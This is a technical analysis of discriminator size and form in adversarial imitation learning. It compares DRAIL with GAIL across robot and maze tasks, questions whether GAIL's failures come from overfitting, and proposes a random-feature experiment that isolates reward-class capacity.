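Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data and are best known for generating images. In 2024 Lai, Wang and colleagues, in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned one into a discriminator, in a method called DRAIL. To score a state-action pair, they add random noise to it and ask the network to predict the noise twice, once with the label "expert" and once with the label "learner". If the squared errors are $L_+$ and $L_-$, the discriminator's output is

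$$D=\frac{e^{-L_+}}{e^{-L_+}+e^{-L_-}}.$$

The output is above one half when the expert label gives the better prediction. Training uses the ordinary classification loss, so the network still learns to separate the two sets of data.

Lai and colleagues compared DRAIL with GAIL and several other methods, using five random seeds. The table gives the final success rates for four tasks, the return for Walker, and differences between the discriminators.

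| Task | GAIL | DRAIL | Hidden width, GAIL and DRAIL | DRAIL's discriminator learning rate relative to GAIL's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68.6% | 96.8% | 64 and 128 | The same |
| Pushing a block | 33.7% | 95.8% | 64 and 1,024 | 125 times |
| Rotating a block in a robot hand | 43.8% | 93.9% | 128 and 128 | The same |
| Four-legged robot reaching a goal | 22.0% | 39.0% | 64 and 1,024 | 10 times |
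| Walker | 3,581 | 5,381 | 64 and 1,024 | 400 times |

On Walker, DRAIL does better than GAIL even though its discriminator has more than 200 times as many weights and a much higher learning rate. This is true even with a single demonstration of 1,000 pairs, where DRAIL's return was 4,960 and GAIL's was 961, compared with 5,637 for the expert. Large discriminators therefore need not overfit harmfully, even when demonstrations are scarce.

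The form of the discriminator changed along with its size, so the experiment doesn't show that a larger reward class is better. The most informative comparison is the hand task, where the two discriminators have the same width and learning rate, and DRAIL's has one layer fewer and slightly fewer weights. The success rate still more than doubles. The form of the reward seems to matter more than the size of the network here, perhaps because the added noise blurs small differences between pairs.

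GAIL's results with different amounts of expert data hint at why it did badly. On Walker, its return fell steadily from 3,581 with five demonstrations to 961 with one, as we would expect if overfitting played a part. On the block-pushing task, its success rate was 34% with about 20,000 expert pairs, 24% with 10,000, 44% with 5,000 and 33% with 2,000. Success did not rise consistently with the amount of data, although ten times as much data should reduce overfitting. The standard deviations between runs were 24 to 38 percentage points, which suggests unstable training.

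Lai and colleagues say that GAIL's discriminator overfits, and illustrate this with a toy task in which the expert's action is a broken sine wave of the state plus a little noise. GAIL's score is high only in a narrow band around the demonstrations, while DRAIL's falls off gradually. But the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the expert's actions do lie in a narrow band, and most new expert pairs from the same states would also fall inside it. The picture shows that GAIL's reward gives little guidance outside the band, which could be saturation. Scores on held-out pairs would show whether the discriminator also overfits.

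### Discriminators for text

The discriminator that Wiliński and colleagues used for language-model answers had only 44 weights and eight input scores, so it had little room to memorise individual answers. A large language model that reads the full text would have a far richer reward class. It might identify the expert by a particular use of punctuation, and because held-out expert answers would share that punctuation, comparing training and held-out scores would not reveal the problem. To detect it, the experimenter would also have to rewrite the expert's and the learner's answers in one style and check whether the discriminator's scores changed.

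### Varying capacity alone

None of these experiments isolates the effect of capacity. Changing a network's depth or width also changes how it trains, and penalties and bottlenecks alter the reward signal even when data are unlimited. Removing the actions from the input comes closest to changing only the reward class, but it also removes information about behaviour.

Linear rewards on frozen random features would allow a cleaner test, because the adversary can compute the worst reward exactly. The experimenter could use the first 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 features from one fixed list, so that each class contains the previous one, and keep the largest absolute reward at 1. Chen and colleagues already used kernel rewards of this form, but they compared them with trained networks, not with larger or smaller sets of features.

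For each number of features, the experimenter would vary the number of demonstrations and record both the return and the gap between training and held-out scores. If capacity causes overfitting, the gap should grow as features are added and shrink as demonstrations are added, and the number of features that gives the best return should rise with the number of demonstrations. If the return falls while the gap stays near zero, the extra features do harm in some other way, for example by making the reward harder for the policy to optimize.
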